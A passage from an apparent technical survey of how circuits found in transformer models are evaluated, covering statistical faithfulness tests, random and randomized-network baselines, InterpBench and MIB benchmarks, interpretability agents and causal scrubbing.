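With ε = 0.1, the null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit scores higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. This describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes unless the data reject the hypothesis, and passing is easier with less data. A circuit that outscores the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes (p = 0.18), but one that does so on 20 of 100 fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of each difference, so a circuit passes if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest, but fails if it is very slightly worse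 than the model on every prompt.

The independence test asks whether ablating the circuit removes everything relevant to the task:

H₀: s(C̄) is independent of s(M)

If the circuit alone performs the task, the rest of the model should not score higher on the prompts where the full model scores higher. The test measures the dependence between the two sets of scores and compares it with the dependence that arises by chance when one set is shuffled across prompts many times. Again, a circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

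The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Removing an edge e changes the circuit's score by an average absolute amount δ(e). Even a useless edge may have a small effect, so the researchers need to know what size of effect to ignore. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, e′, and record the change. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives a distribution of effects for edges that are presumably useless. For each edge in the circuit, the null hypothesis is:

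H₀: P(δ(e) > δ(e′)) > 0.9

The hypothesis is that, for more than 90% of the useless edges, removing e has a larger effect than removing the useless edge. If the test rejects this hypothesis for even one edge e, the circuit fails.

Testing every edge creates a multiple-comparisons problem. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit. At a threshold of 0.05, as many as 52 necessary edges could look unnecessary by chance. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an edge in a circuit that size is judged unnecessary only if its p-value is below about 0.00005. This keeps the probability of misjudging even one necessary edge below 5%. The correction also makes unnecessary edges harder to detect, which makes the test easier for a circuit to pass, especially a large one.

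### Results for six circuits

The researchers applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known, and to four circuits that people had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", comes from a two-layer model with no MLPs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
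| X-Proportion (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reverse (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, because their outputs are identical to the full model's. Among the others, the IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the Greater-Than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. By this measure, the induction circuit is furthest from its model, even though it passes the other two tests.

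These results also depend on the ablation method. Shi and colleagues used resample ablation on edges for IOI, as ACDC does. Under mean ablation at the specified token positions, the same circuit averaged about 150% of the model's logit difference, so it might have failed the equivalence test because its logit difference was too high instead of too low.

The docstring circuit's minimality result is doubtful. The paper's main text reports that the circuit passes, but an appendix reports that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the useless ones. The main text also notes that the useless edges in this small model have effects close to zero, so an edge can have a larger effect than those and still contribute almost nothing.

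To see how much the excess edges matter, the researchers removed edges from each circuit cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest individual effects. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% in the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. This is better evidence of excess than the minimality test, which removes edges one at a time and so can make redundant edges look useless.

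Every node in the IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test. That is consistent with this result, because a head can be necessary even if some of its edges are not.

### Comparing the circuit with random ones

The other two tests replace the ideal standard with a random circuit, R. To build one, Shi and colleagues add random paths from input to output until they reach a chosen number of edges. Let D(M, C) be the average squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's, so that a lower value means a more faithful circuit. The null hypothesis for sufficiency is that the circuit is more faithful than fewer than a share q of random circuits:

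H₀: P(D(M, C) < D(M, R)) < q

This time the null hypothesis is that the circuit is bad, so rejecting it is a success. With q = 0.9 and 100 random circuits, a circuit must beat at least 96 of them to pass.

All four circuits from trained models beat much larger random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did better than random circuits with 90% of the edges.

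The last result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a task depends on 50 particular edges. If a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 0.9, it contains all 50 about 0.5% of the time. The rest each lack at least one edge the task needs, and under resample ablation the missing edges also carry misleading information. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that if only the circuit's edges matter to the task, a random circuit should be as faithful as the circuit about as often as it contains the whole circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit did, although the two had looked similar in the sufficiency test.

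*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the sufficiency test to circuits found by an algorithm. With q lowered to 0.8, these circuits beat random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size on IOI and Greater-Than, and up to 80% on docstring. The IOI circuit contained 0.4% of the model's nodes. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the manual circuits, because the algorithm selects nodes and q is lower.

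Partial necessity asks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one:

H₀: P(D(M, C̄) > D(M, R̄)) ≤ q

Shi and colleagues compared the effect of ablating each of four circuits with the effect of ablating random circuits of the same size. All four passed when they drew the random circuits only from edges outside the circuit being tested. This is a weak requirement, because a circuit that includes a few vital edges will pass even if most of its other edges are useless. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed.

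### When removing everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits until they covered the whole model. On IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone.

They suggest that every edge in the circuit may be essential, so ablating any random circuit that overlaps it would do similar damage. But that doesn't explain why the smaller ablation did more damage, and many of the edges in these two circuits turned out to be removable.

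The corrupted activations are a more likely explanation, since the effect disappeared under zero ablation. If every edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt, the model processes that prompt. For an IOI prompt with three unrelated names, the logit difference should then be near zero. If only the circuit is corrupted, the rest of the model still processes the clean prompt, and the mixture may favor the wrong name. Suppose the full model scores 3, the corrupted prompt gives 0, and the mixture gives −1. Ablating everything then changes the score by 3, while ablating only the circuit changes it by 4.

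A large drop in performance after ablation can come partly from mixing activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, particularly when the circuit's activations are replaced with corrupted ones.

### Why random edges are easy to beat

Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 copying circuits in Pythia models, and each beat 100 random edge sets of the same size. The random sets did not have to form connected paths, so many of their edges may not have been on any path to the model's output.

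Even connected random sets would have little chance. The circuits in the largest model contain about 3% of its edges. If copying required ten particular edges, a random set of that size would contain all ten with a probability of about 0.03¹⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. In the smallest model, where the circuits contain about 31% of the edges, the probability would be about one in 120,000. A circuit can pass such a test while missing much of the mechanism, because it only has to beat sets that contain almost none of it. The test also cannot help researchers choose between circuits. All 75 circuits passed, even though some pairs from the same model share fewer than half of their edges.

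A more demanding baseline adds random edges to a circuit that already partly works. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five word-frequency conditions. Adding the edges they describe as specific to one condition raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1% to 3%.

Random sets can also match the circuit's composition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each circuit with a control set from outside it that has the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP layers:

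necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If an intact model is 90% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 80% without the control set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 20)/90, or 0.67. Matching the control set to the circuit by component type prevents the circuit from looking important just because it contains more MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. An exact match is hardly possible in the Gemma-2 models, though, because their EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP layers, which leaves too few outside the circuit to fill a control set.

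Ablating circuits of heads and MLP layers did clearly more damage than ablating their controls on five of six tasks, with Boolean logic the exception. The study also made a harder comparison, between ablating a task's own circuit and ablating the circuits for the other five tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with relevance patching.

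Many of these components may therefore be necessary for almost everything the model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

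Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's circuit, although removing the IOI neurons did not change IOI accuracy.

If a circuit does no better than another task's circuit, that undermines the claim that it explains how the model performs one task in particular. A random baseline would not have revealed this problem. The circuit can still be necessary, and it may be worth studying as a mechanism shared between tasks, as the paper suggests.

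### The dead salmon

As in Khadka's specificity check, a random set of edges is also a weak baseline because no search selected it. Researchers need to run the search on a network without the mechanism to learn how good a result the search can produce when there is nothing to find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the photographs.

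The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests at a threshold of 0.001, about ten would be significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all of these false positives.

*The Dead Salmons* reproduces the error with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 film reviews, extracted the main directions of variation in each layer, and tested whether each one correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations were significant at 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to survive that correction.

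They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the sentiment from the model's activations, and it did better than chance. The model's random layers still pass along some information about which words are in a review, and words such as "terrible" are enough to make a fair guess. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Beating chance therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about sentiment. Testing that claim requires a comparison with a randomized network rather than with random guessing.

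### Turning the comparison into a p-value

To make the comparison, researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomized networks. If T is the score that measures how well the explanation fits:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 99 randomized networks, p is 1/100 = 0.01 if none matches the trained network's score, and 8/100 = 0.08 if seven do. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the trained network is one of the 100 being ranked. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have at most a 1% chance of ranking first without a tie. The test is valid for any B, but a small B limits how low p can go. With 20 randomized networks, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

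The researchers applied this test to probes on a trained BERT model, using 100 randomized networks. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than random guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from that of the randomized networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but most of it is already available from the words themselves, and the comparison measures only what the trained layers add.

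For circuits, the main obstacle is computing time, because every randomized network requires its own search. One ACDC search took Bayat Makou and colleagues between 80 seconds and 3.5 hours, depending on the model. At 3.5 hours each, 99 searches would take about two weeks, and 20 would take about three days.

Testing many circuits also requires a correction here. Applying the same formula to the random edge sets gives each of the 75 copying circuits a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for 75 tests lowers the threshold to 0.00067, which no circuit could meet with fewer than 1,499 random sets.

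The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bayat Makou and colleagues use for their statistical tests, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false positive. It sorts the m p-values from low to high, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. Here the largest of the 75 p-values is 0.0099, which is below 0.05 × 75/75 = 0.05, so all 75 results are significant.

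### Circuit searches in scrambled networks

Conmy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about circuit searches. They took a small transformer that could do the induction task and shuffled the numbers inside each layer's query, key and value weights. The scrambled network could no longer do the task, but it kept properties such as the average size of the activations. They ran three discovery methods on it, searching for a circuit whose output resembled that of the original, trained network. Since the scrambled network could not do the task, a good match would be a warning sign about the methods.

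All three methods matched the original output much more closely in the trained network than in the scrambled one, so their results depended on what the model had learned. But with zero ablation, head importance scoring and subnetwork probing could also improve the match in the scrambled network. With corrupted activations, subnetwork probing could still do so to some extent. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

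A method could improve the match without creating a working induction circuit. Removing components that produce nonsense, for example, might make the output more like ordinary text but leave the model still unable to continue a repeated sequence. The experiment also covered only one task in a small model, so it cannot show how often searches in large language models produce false circuits.

Other evidence is less direct. *The Dead Salmons* reports that the exhaustive searches through tiny logic networks found several incompatible explanations even when the networks were random. It also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing causal abstraction methods, which match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can, in general, find a match in a random network. Neither result gives a false-positive rate for ACDC or EAP-IG.

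### Which network to compare with

Randomizing every weight is one way to build a null model. Others keep different parts of the trained system, so comparing a circuit with each one tests a different hypothesis.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomized | The architecture | Could the method produce this result without any training? |
| Layers randomized | The architecture and the trained token embeddings | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
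| One block re-initialized | Everything learned outside that block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the prompts | Would the method fit arbitrary answers equally well? |
| Early checkpoint | The architecture and part of the training | Did the result appear along with the ability? |

An experiment on place names illustrates the second row. Researchers trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from activations in Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomized layers lowered this to about 38%. In the trained model, the figure rose slightly, and by the last layers it was clearly higher than in the randomized models. A comparison with a network whose embeddings were also randomized would not have shown how much of the location information was already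 in the trained embeddings.

One way to shuffle the labels for a circuit search is to randomly swap which of two names counts as correct on each prompt. If the search still finds a circuit that scores well on those prompts, the search is flexible enough to fit noise. This check does not apply when the score is the KL divergence from the full model's output, because that score uses no labels.

Early checkpoints can show that a seemingly good property of a circuit has little to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* followed OLMo-2-1B through training and measured how consistently the same components appeared in circuits for different prompts. Accuracy was near chance for most of training, yet consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a task.

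The choice of score matters as much as the choice of null model. Suppose T is the logit difference that a circuit recovers. A random network has almost no logit difference to recover, so the trained network will easily score higher, but this shows only that the trained network can do the task. Normalized faithfulness can favor the random network instead. If a random network has an average logit difference of 0.02 and its empty circuit has 0.01, a circuit that also has 0.02 is 100% faithful. It would then score higher than a good circuit in the trained model that is 95% faithful, even though the random network barely shows the behavior.

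Re-initializing a single block avoids part of this difficulty if the model can still partly do the task. It is also a more specific test, since a circuit that supposedly runs through that block should perform worse. But if the model can't do the task at all, the comparison is as uninformative as one with a fully random network.

### Can a random network contain a real mechanism?

One objection to these comparisons is that random networks can contain useful structure. A large untrained network has so many subnetworks that some may perform a task by chance. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found accurate image classifiers inside untrained networks by choosing which weights to keep. So a search that succeeds in a random network may have found a subnetwork that really performs the task.

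*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) shows that transformers with random inner layers can learn tasks such as decimal addition, retrieving an item from a long text, and checking whether parentheses balance. The only trained layers were those that convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions.

Models with trained embeddings and random layers organize information differently from fully trained ones. On addition, the ten most important directions captured 73% of the variance in the embeddings of the partly random models, compared with 41% in fully trained models. After the first layer, they captured 63% in the partly random models and 92% in the fully trained ones. This fits the idea that the trained embeddings arrange the input so that the random layers can process it usefully.

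A working subgraph in a random network is not always an illusion, as the objection says, but a circuit is a claim about how the intact model performs a task. If a subgraph can do the task and the intact network cannot, the search has created the ability by removing the other components. The same search could do this in a trained model, and the resulting circuit would not explain the model's behavior.

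The partly random transformers are different because the intact networks can do the task. They have a mechanism for it, even though training did not shape their inner layers, so they cannot serve as null models for that task. Combining random layers with embeddings from an ordinary trained model is safer, because those embeddings were not trained with the random layers. In either case, researchers should check that the intact network fails at the task before counting a circuit in it as a false positive.

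## Does agreement with a known answer show that a discovery method works?

Running a discovery method on a scrambled network can show how easily it finds a circuit that doesn't exist. To test whether the method finds real circuits, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. They use three kinds of reference circuit.

| Answer key | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
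| A circuit that researchers published earlier | Whether a method agrees with earlier work on an ordinary trained model | Whether the earlier work was right |
| A model compiled from a program | Whether a method recovers the program's structure | Whether the method works on trained weights |
| A model trained to contain a chosen circuit | Whether a method finds that circuit among trained weights | Whether the method works in a large model with many overlapping circuits |

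### Published circuits

Conmy et al. and Syed et al. judged their methods partly by how well they recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. These circuits come from ordinary trained models, but they also reflect those researchers' choices.

The IOI circuit lists only attention heads because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) resample-ablated each component of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts. Ablating the first MLP layer changed the model's answer 99.9% of the time. A method is therefore correct to include this layer, but the inclusion counts as an error under the answer key from the ACDC study, which omits the layer.

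The evidence about the heads is weaker. For a quarter of the circuit's heads, ablating the head on its own changed the answer on at most 0.8% of prompts, which is also the median for components outside the circuit. But some of these heads may be backup heads, whose importance single ablations can hide.

A method can also score lower for leaving out edges that the model doesn't need. Shi and colleagues found that about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit could be removed, so a search that omitted them would appear to have missed a fifth of the circuit.

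### Overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness

Even if the known circuit is correct, a discovered circuit can contain most of its components and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, and that of the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51%. A circuit can contain the right heads but lack the connections between them, or lack MLP layers that the known circuit omits.

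Overlap also gives every edge equal weight. On subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of about 250 edges, found by EAP and EAP-IG, with a circuit based on exact patching. The EAP circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful. They suspect that the EAP circuit lacked one crucial edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer.

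They also tested whether overlap predicts how well one task's circuit works on another task. Across nine tasks, the correlation between node overlap and faithfulness was 0.86. This is strong, but circuits with almost nothing in common would be expected to fail on each other's tasks. At moderate overlap, node overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming a capital's country. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

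Overlap could still be useful if the reference circuit were reliable. A faithful circuit may be incomplete, and comparing it with the true circuit would show what is missing.

### Training a known circuit into a model

Tracr models provide a more reliable answer key, although which edges were correct in the X-Proportion model still depended on the replacement value. But these compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and activations, and they don't store several features in overlapping directions, as trained networks seem to do. A method that works well on them could therefore fail on trained networks.

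Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to contain known circuits. InterpBench has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. For each program, the researchers assign every node to a component of the new network, which also has spare components. Training has three goals:

- **Assigned components.** If a researcher patches a program node with its value from another input, and patches the assigned component in the same way, the program and the network should give the same output.
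- **Spare components.** Patching a spare component should not change the network's output.
- **Ordinary behavior.** Without any patching, the network should give the right answer.

An earlier training method had no objective for spare components. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned component does this, but two spare components add x and −x, which cancel. The output is then correct both without patching and when a researcher patches the assigned component. Patching one of the spare components changes the output, so they are not idle. Gupta and colleagues found spare components that affected the output in networks trained by the earlier method.

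In the 16 main program-based models, resample-ablating a single spare component almost never changed the output. Mean ablation gave similar results, but zero ablation did not. On a task that compares the numbers of open and closed brackets, half of the spare components, when set to zero, changed the output at least 75% of the time.

Some of the true circuits also fail an ordinary faithfulness test. When the researchers mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. It was 53% on the bracket task and 0% on the X-Proportion task, where an answer counts as wrong if it is off by at least 0.05. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raised X-Proportion accuracy to 84%, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1.

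Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many nodes at once pushes activations outside their normal range, and they expect the same problem in realistic models. The training procedure may also contribute, because it patched spare components one at a time and several together could still have an effect. For later models, they patched random groups of spare components.

### Do built-in circuits resemble ordinary ones?

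Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ordinarily trained networks on the same tasks. On the X-Proportion task, the KL divergence between a network's weight distribution and the ordinary network's was 0.16 for the network with a built-in circuit and 6.87 for the Tracr model. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds on five tasks and recorded the accuracy of the resulting circuits. The accuracies for the ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for the networks with built-in circuits and 0.57 with those for the Tracr networks.

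Built-in circuits are therefore more realistic than compiled ones, but the comparison is limited evidence that they resemble natural circuits. Two networks can have the same distribution of weights arranged in completely different ways. The ordinary networks in the comparison were also tiny and learned only one task each, whereas a language model's components serve many tasks.

The models with built-in circuits also had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they met the patching goals perfectly. Small gradients could disadvantage methods that rely on them. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing on these models, although the two had performed similarly when Conmy and colleagues tested them against circuits found by hand. Plain EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG, which also uses gradients, was not significantly different from ACDC, so small gradients do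 not affect all gradient-based methods equally.

### Missed edges and spurious edges

When a circuit is known, researchers can count missed edges and spurious edges separately. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this on the 16 main InterpBench tasks in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations without intervening on the model. It then uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of a few earlier components, and treats these predictors as that component's inputs.

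| Method | Missed edges per task | Spurious edges per task | Missed edges as a share of errors | Average share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% | 30% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% | 40% |

Missed edges are the larger problem for all three methods, but about a quarter of the edges that EAP-IG and CircuitLasso return are spurious, as are 44% of EAP's. The true circuits have 3.3 edges on average, and EAP-IG finds about 1.7 of these per task and adds 0.5 spurious ones. All of CircuitLasso's spurious edges come from two tasks.

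The balance between the two errors also depends on the cut-off, because keeping more edges means missing fewer real ones but including more spurious ones. Yin and colleagues do not state how they chose the cut-offs for EAP and EAP-IG.

The same balance may not hold in ordinary models. The true circuits here have only two to eight edges, and nine of the 16 have two. A small model also has few edges that a method could wrongly include. If a method wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant edges, it adds about one edge in a model with 100 of them, but more than 300 in GPT-2 small. Ordinary models also have many components with small effects, so it is less clear which edges should count as spurious.

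Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on large language models. The low share of true edges found is therefore a warning, but not a conclusive one, since the InterpBench models' unusually small gradients might partly explain a method's failure.

### MIB: scoring circuits at many sizes

The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues mostly avoids answer keys. Its circuit track measures faithfulness in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions, though the benchmark does not test every model on every task. Mueller and colleagues chose the two question-answering tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, which makes it harder for a method to succeed through tuning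 on familiar examples.

Each task has training prompts for finding circuits, validation prompts for tuning the method, a public test set and a private test set. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Each prompt also comes with fixed corrupted versions, so the task is defined the same way for every method.

Each method must produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Mueller and colleagues plot normalized faithfulness f against k, the share of edges kept, and calculate two areas:

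CPR = area under f(k)

CMD = area between f(k) and 1

A method gets a high CPR by finding components that help performance, and a low CMD by finding a circuit that matches the model. Using several circuit sizes prevents a researcher from reporting only the most favorable one.

However, both areas give most of the weight to large circuits. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 5% of the edges, and 1 from 10% upward. Its CMD would be about 0.07, far better than the 0.68 to 0.75 that random circuits scored. But 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small is more than 1,600 edges, and researchers usually want smaller circuits than that.

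The benchmark also includes one model with a built-in IOI circuit. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a true edge above an irrelevant one, so guessing should give 0.5. The table compares these results with CMD on IOI in two ordinary models, using corrupted prompts for the search.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Built-in circuit (higher is better) |
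|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Exact patching did best in GPT-2 small but did worse than random ranking on the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result. The built-in results come from only one model, and random ranking differed from its expected score by 0.06, so small differences in those results mean little.

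Methods also get higher faithfulness scores when their search resembles the test. EAP scored better with corrupted prompts than with means or fitted constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses corrupted prompts. On the built-in circuit, however, EAP did slightly better with means or fitted constants.

These results date from April 2025, when EAP-IG had the best average score. Later that year, the selection procedure from Nikankin and colleagues produced more faithful circuits on the benchmark.

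### AI agents that explain circuits

Researchers have also used published circuits to evaluate AI agents that explain what a circuit's components do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They gave it a known circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, the agent proposed explanations and tested them by examining attention, patching activations and checking which words the component favored. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

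The six tests were IOI in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Greater-Than, completing acronyms, naming the colors of objects, and tracking the contents of boxes. Another language model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the roles in the published study. By this measure, the agent seemed competitive with human experts, though it usually did not match them perfectly. But a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step did about as well. The score therefore did not measure the agent's ability to design new experiments and revise its explanations.

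Some disagreements may reflect problems with the published explanations. One study had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for IOI prompts, but the agent's experiments had not consistently shown the pattern either.

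Claude had also memorized at least one of the known answers. When the researchers asked about the IOI circuit without providing any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. This memorization was easy to miss during the evaluation because Claude didn't mention recognizing the task, most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology, and its answers still contained mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the IOI circuit.

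Without running experiments, Claude guessed an algorithm for the box-tracking task that was much like the published one. Such guesses are easier when there are few plausible roles. The Greater-Than study has only two groups of components, so matching explanations to roles at random would be right about half the time.

To find out whether the systems used the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled results:

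mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

On IOI, accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise levels but fell sharply when α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain the performance, though Claude may have used what it remembered to interpret the evidence. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns that remained visible through the noise.

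### Testing whether components are interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers separately exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend and those that determine what they copy. They measure how much each exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities and average the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

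A good grouping should put heads close to others in their group and far from heads in other groups. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the rest of its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

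On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups averaged 0.21, the agent's groups 0.03 and random groups −0.28. Across the five tasks tested, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones on four tasks, but score and agreement were almost unrelated for IOI in Pythia-160M. This comparison also relies on the published answer keys, which the new test was supposed to make unnecessary.

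The method covers only attention heads, and it evaluates the groups without checking the explanations, so an agent could group heads correctly and misdescribe all of them. An agent could also recall the groups from a paper and score as well as if it had discovered them. Heads that hardly affect the output would look interchangeable even if they do different things, because exchanging their weights changes little. Two heads with the same function in different layers might look different because they receive different inputs. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they found.

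## Does a faithful circuit show that its explanation is right?

An explanation of a circuit usually claims that certain components are enough to do the task and that they do it by following a particular algorithm. A faithfulness score is evidence only about the first claim, because the proposed algorithm isn't used to calculate it.

According to Wang and colleagues, the IOI circuit discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. A rule that discards the most recent name instead would give the same answer on every IOI prompt, because the repeated name is always the most recent one. The circuit would therefore have scored 87% for faithfulness whichever rule the researchers had proposed.

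The evidence for the algorithm comes from separate experiments on the heads. For example, across 500 prompts, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more strongly its output favored that name (a correlation above 0.81). This supports the final step of the repetition rule, but it equally supports the recency rule, which also ends by copying a name. Experiments on one group of heads at a time also can't show that the proposed steps together account for the model's behavior.

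### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole explanation in one experiment. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph whose nodes are features, such as "the first digit is greater than 3", and matches each node to a component of the network. The researcher then replaces the components' activations with activations from other inputs. These can be any inputs for components outside the graph, but a component in the graph needs an input on which its feature has the same value. If the explanation is right, the replacements should not hurt the network's performance.

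Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as possible at once:

1. Pick a random reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each component in the graph that feeds into the current one, pick a random input on which its feature has the same value as on the reference input. This becomes the new reference for everything upstream of that component.
3. For components outside the graph, use activations from a random input.
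4. Continue back to the network's inputs, compute the output from the mixed activations, and score it against the right answer for the original reference input.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the scores.

The result is usually a percentage:

performance recovered = 100% × (scrubbed − shuffled) / (original − shuffled)

Here "original" is the intact network's score, and "shuffled" is its score when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs.

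Suppose a network reads three digits and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Component A checks the first digit, B checks the second, and D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. Component C also reads the digits but has no effect on the answer.

The answer for the reference input (5, 6, 7) is "yes", so under the correct hypothesis, scrubbing can pick any other input with that answer for D, such as (8, 0, 4). On that input, A's check succeeds and B's fails, so A can run on any input whose first digit is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 1), and B on any input whose second digit is 3 or less, such as (9, 2, 5). D still outputs "yes", although none of the original digits remain.

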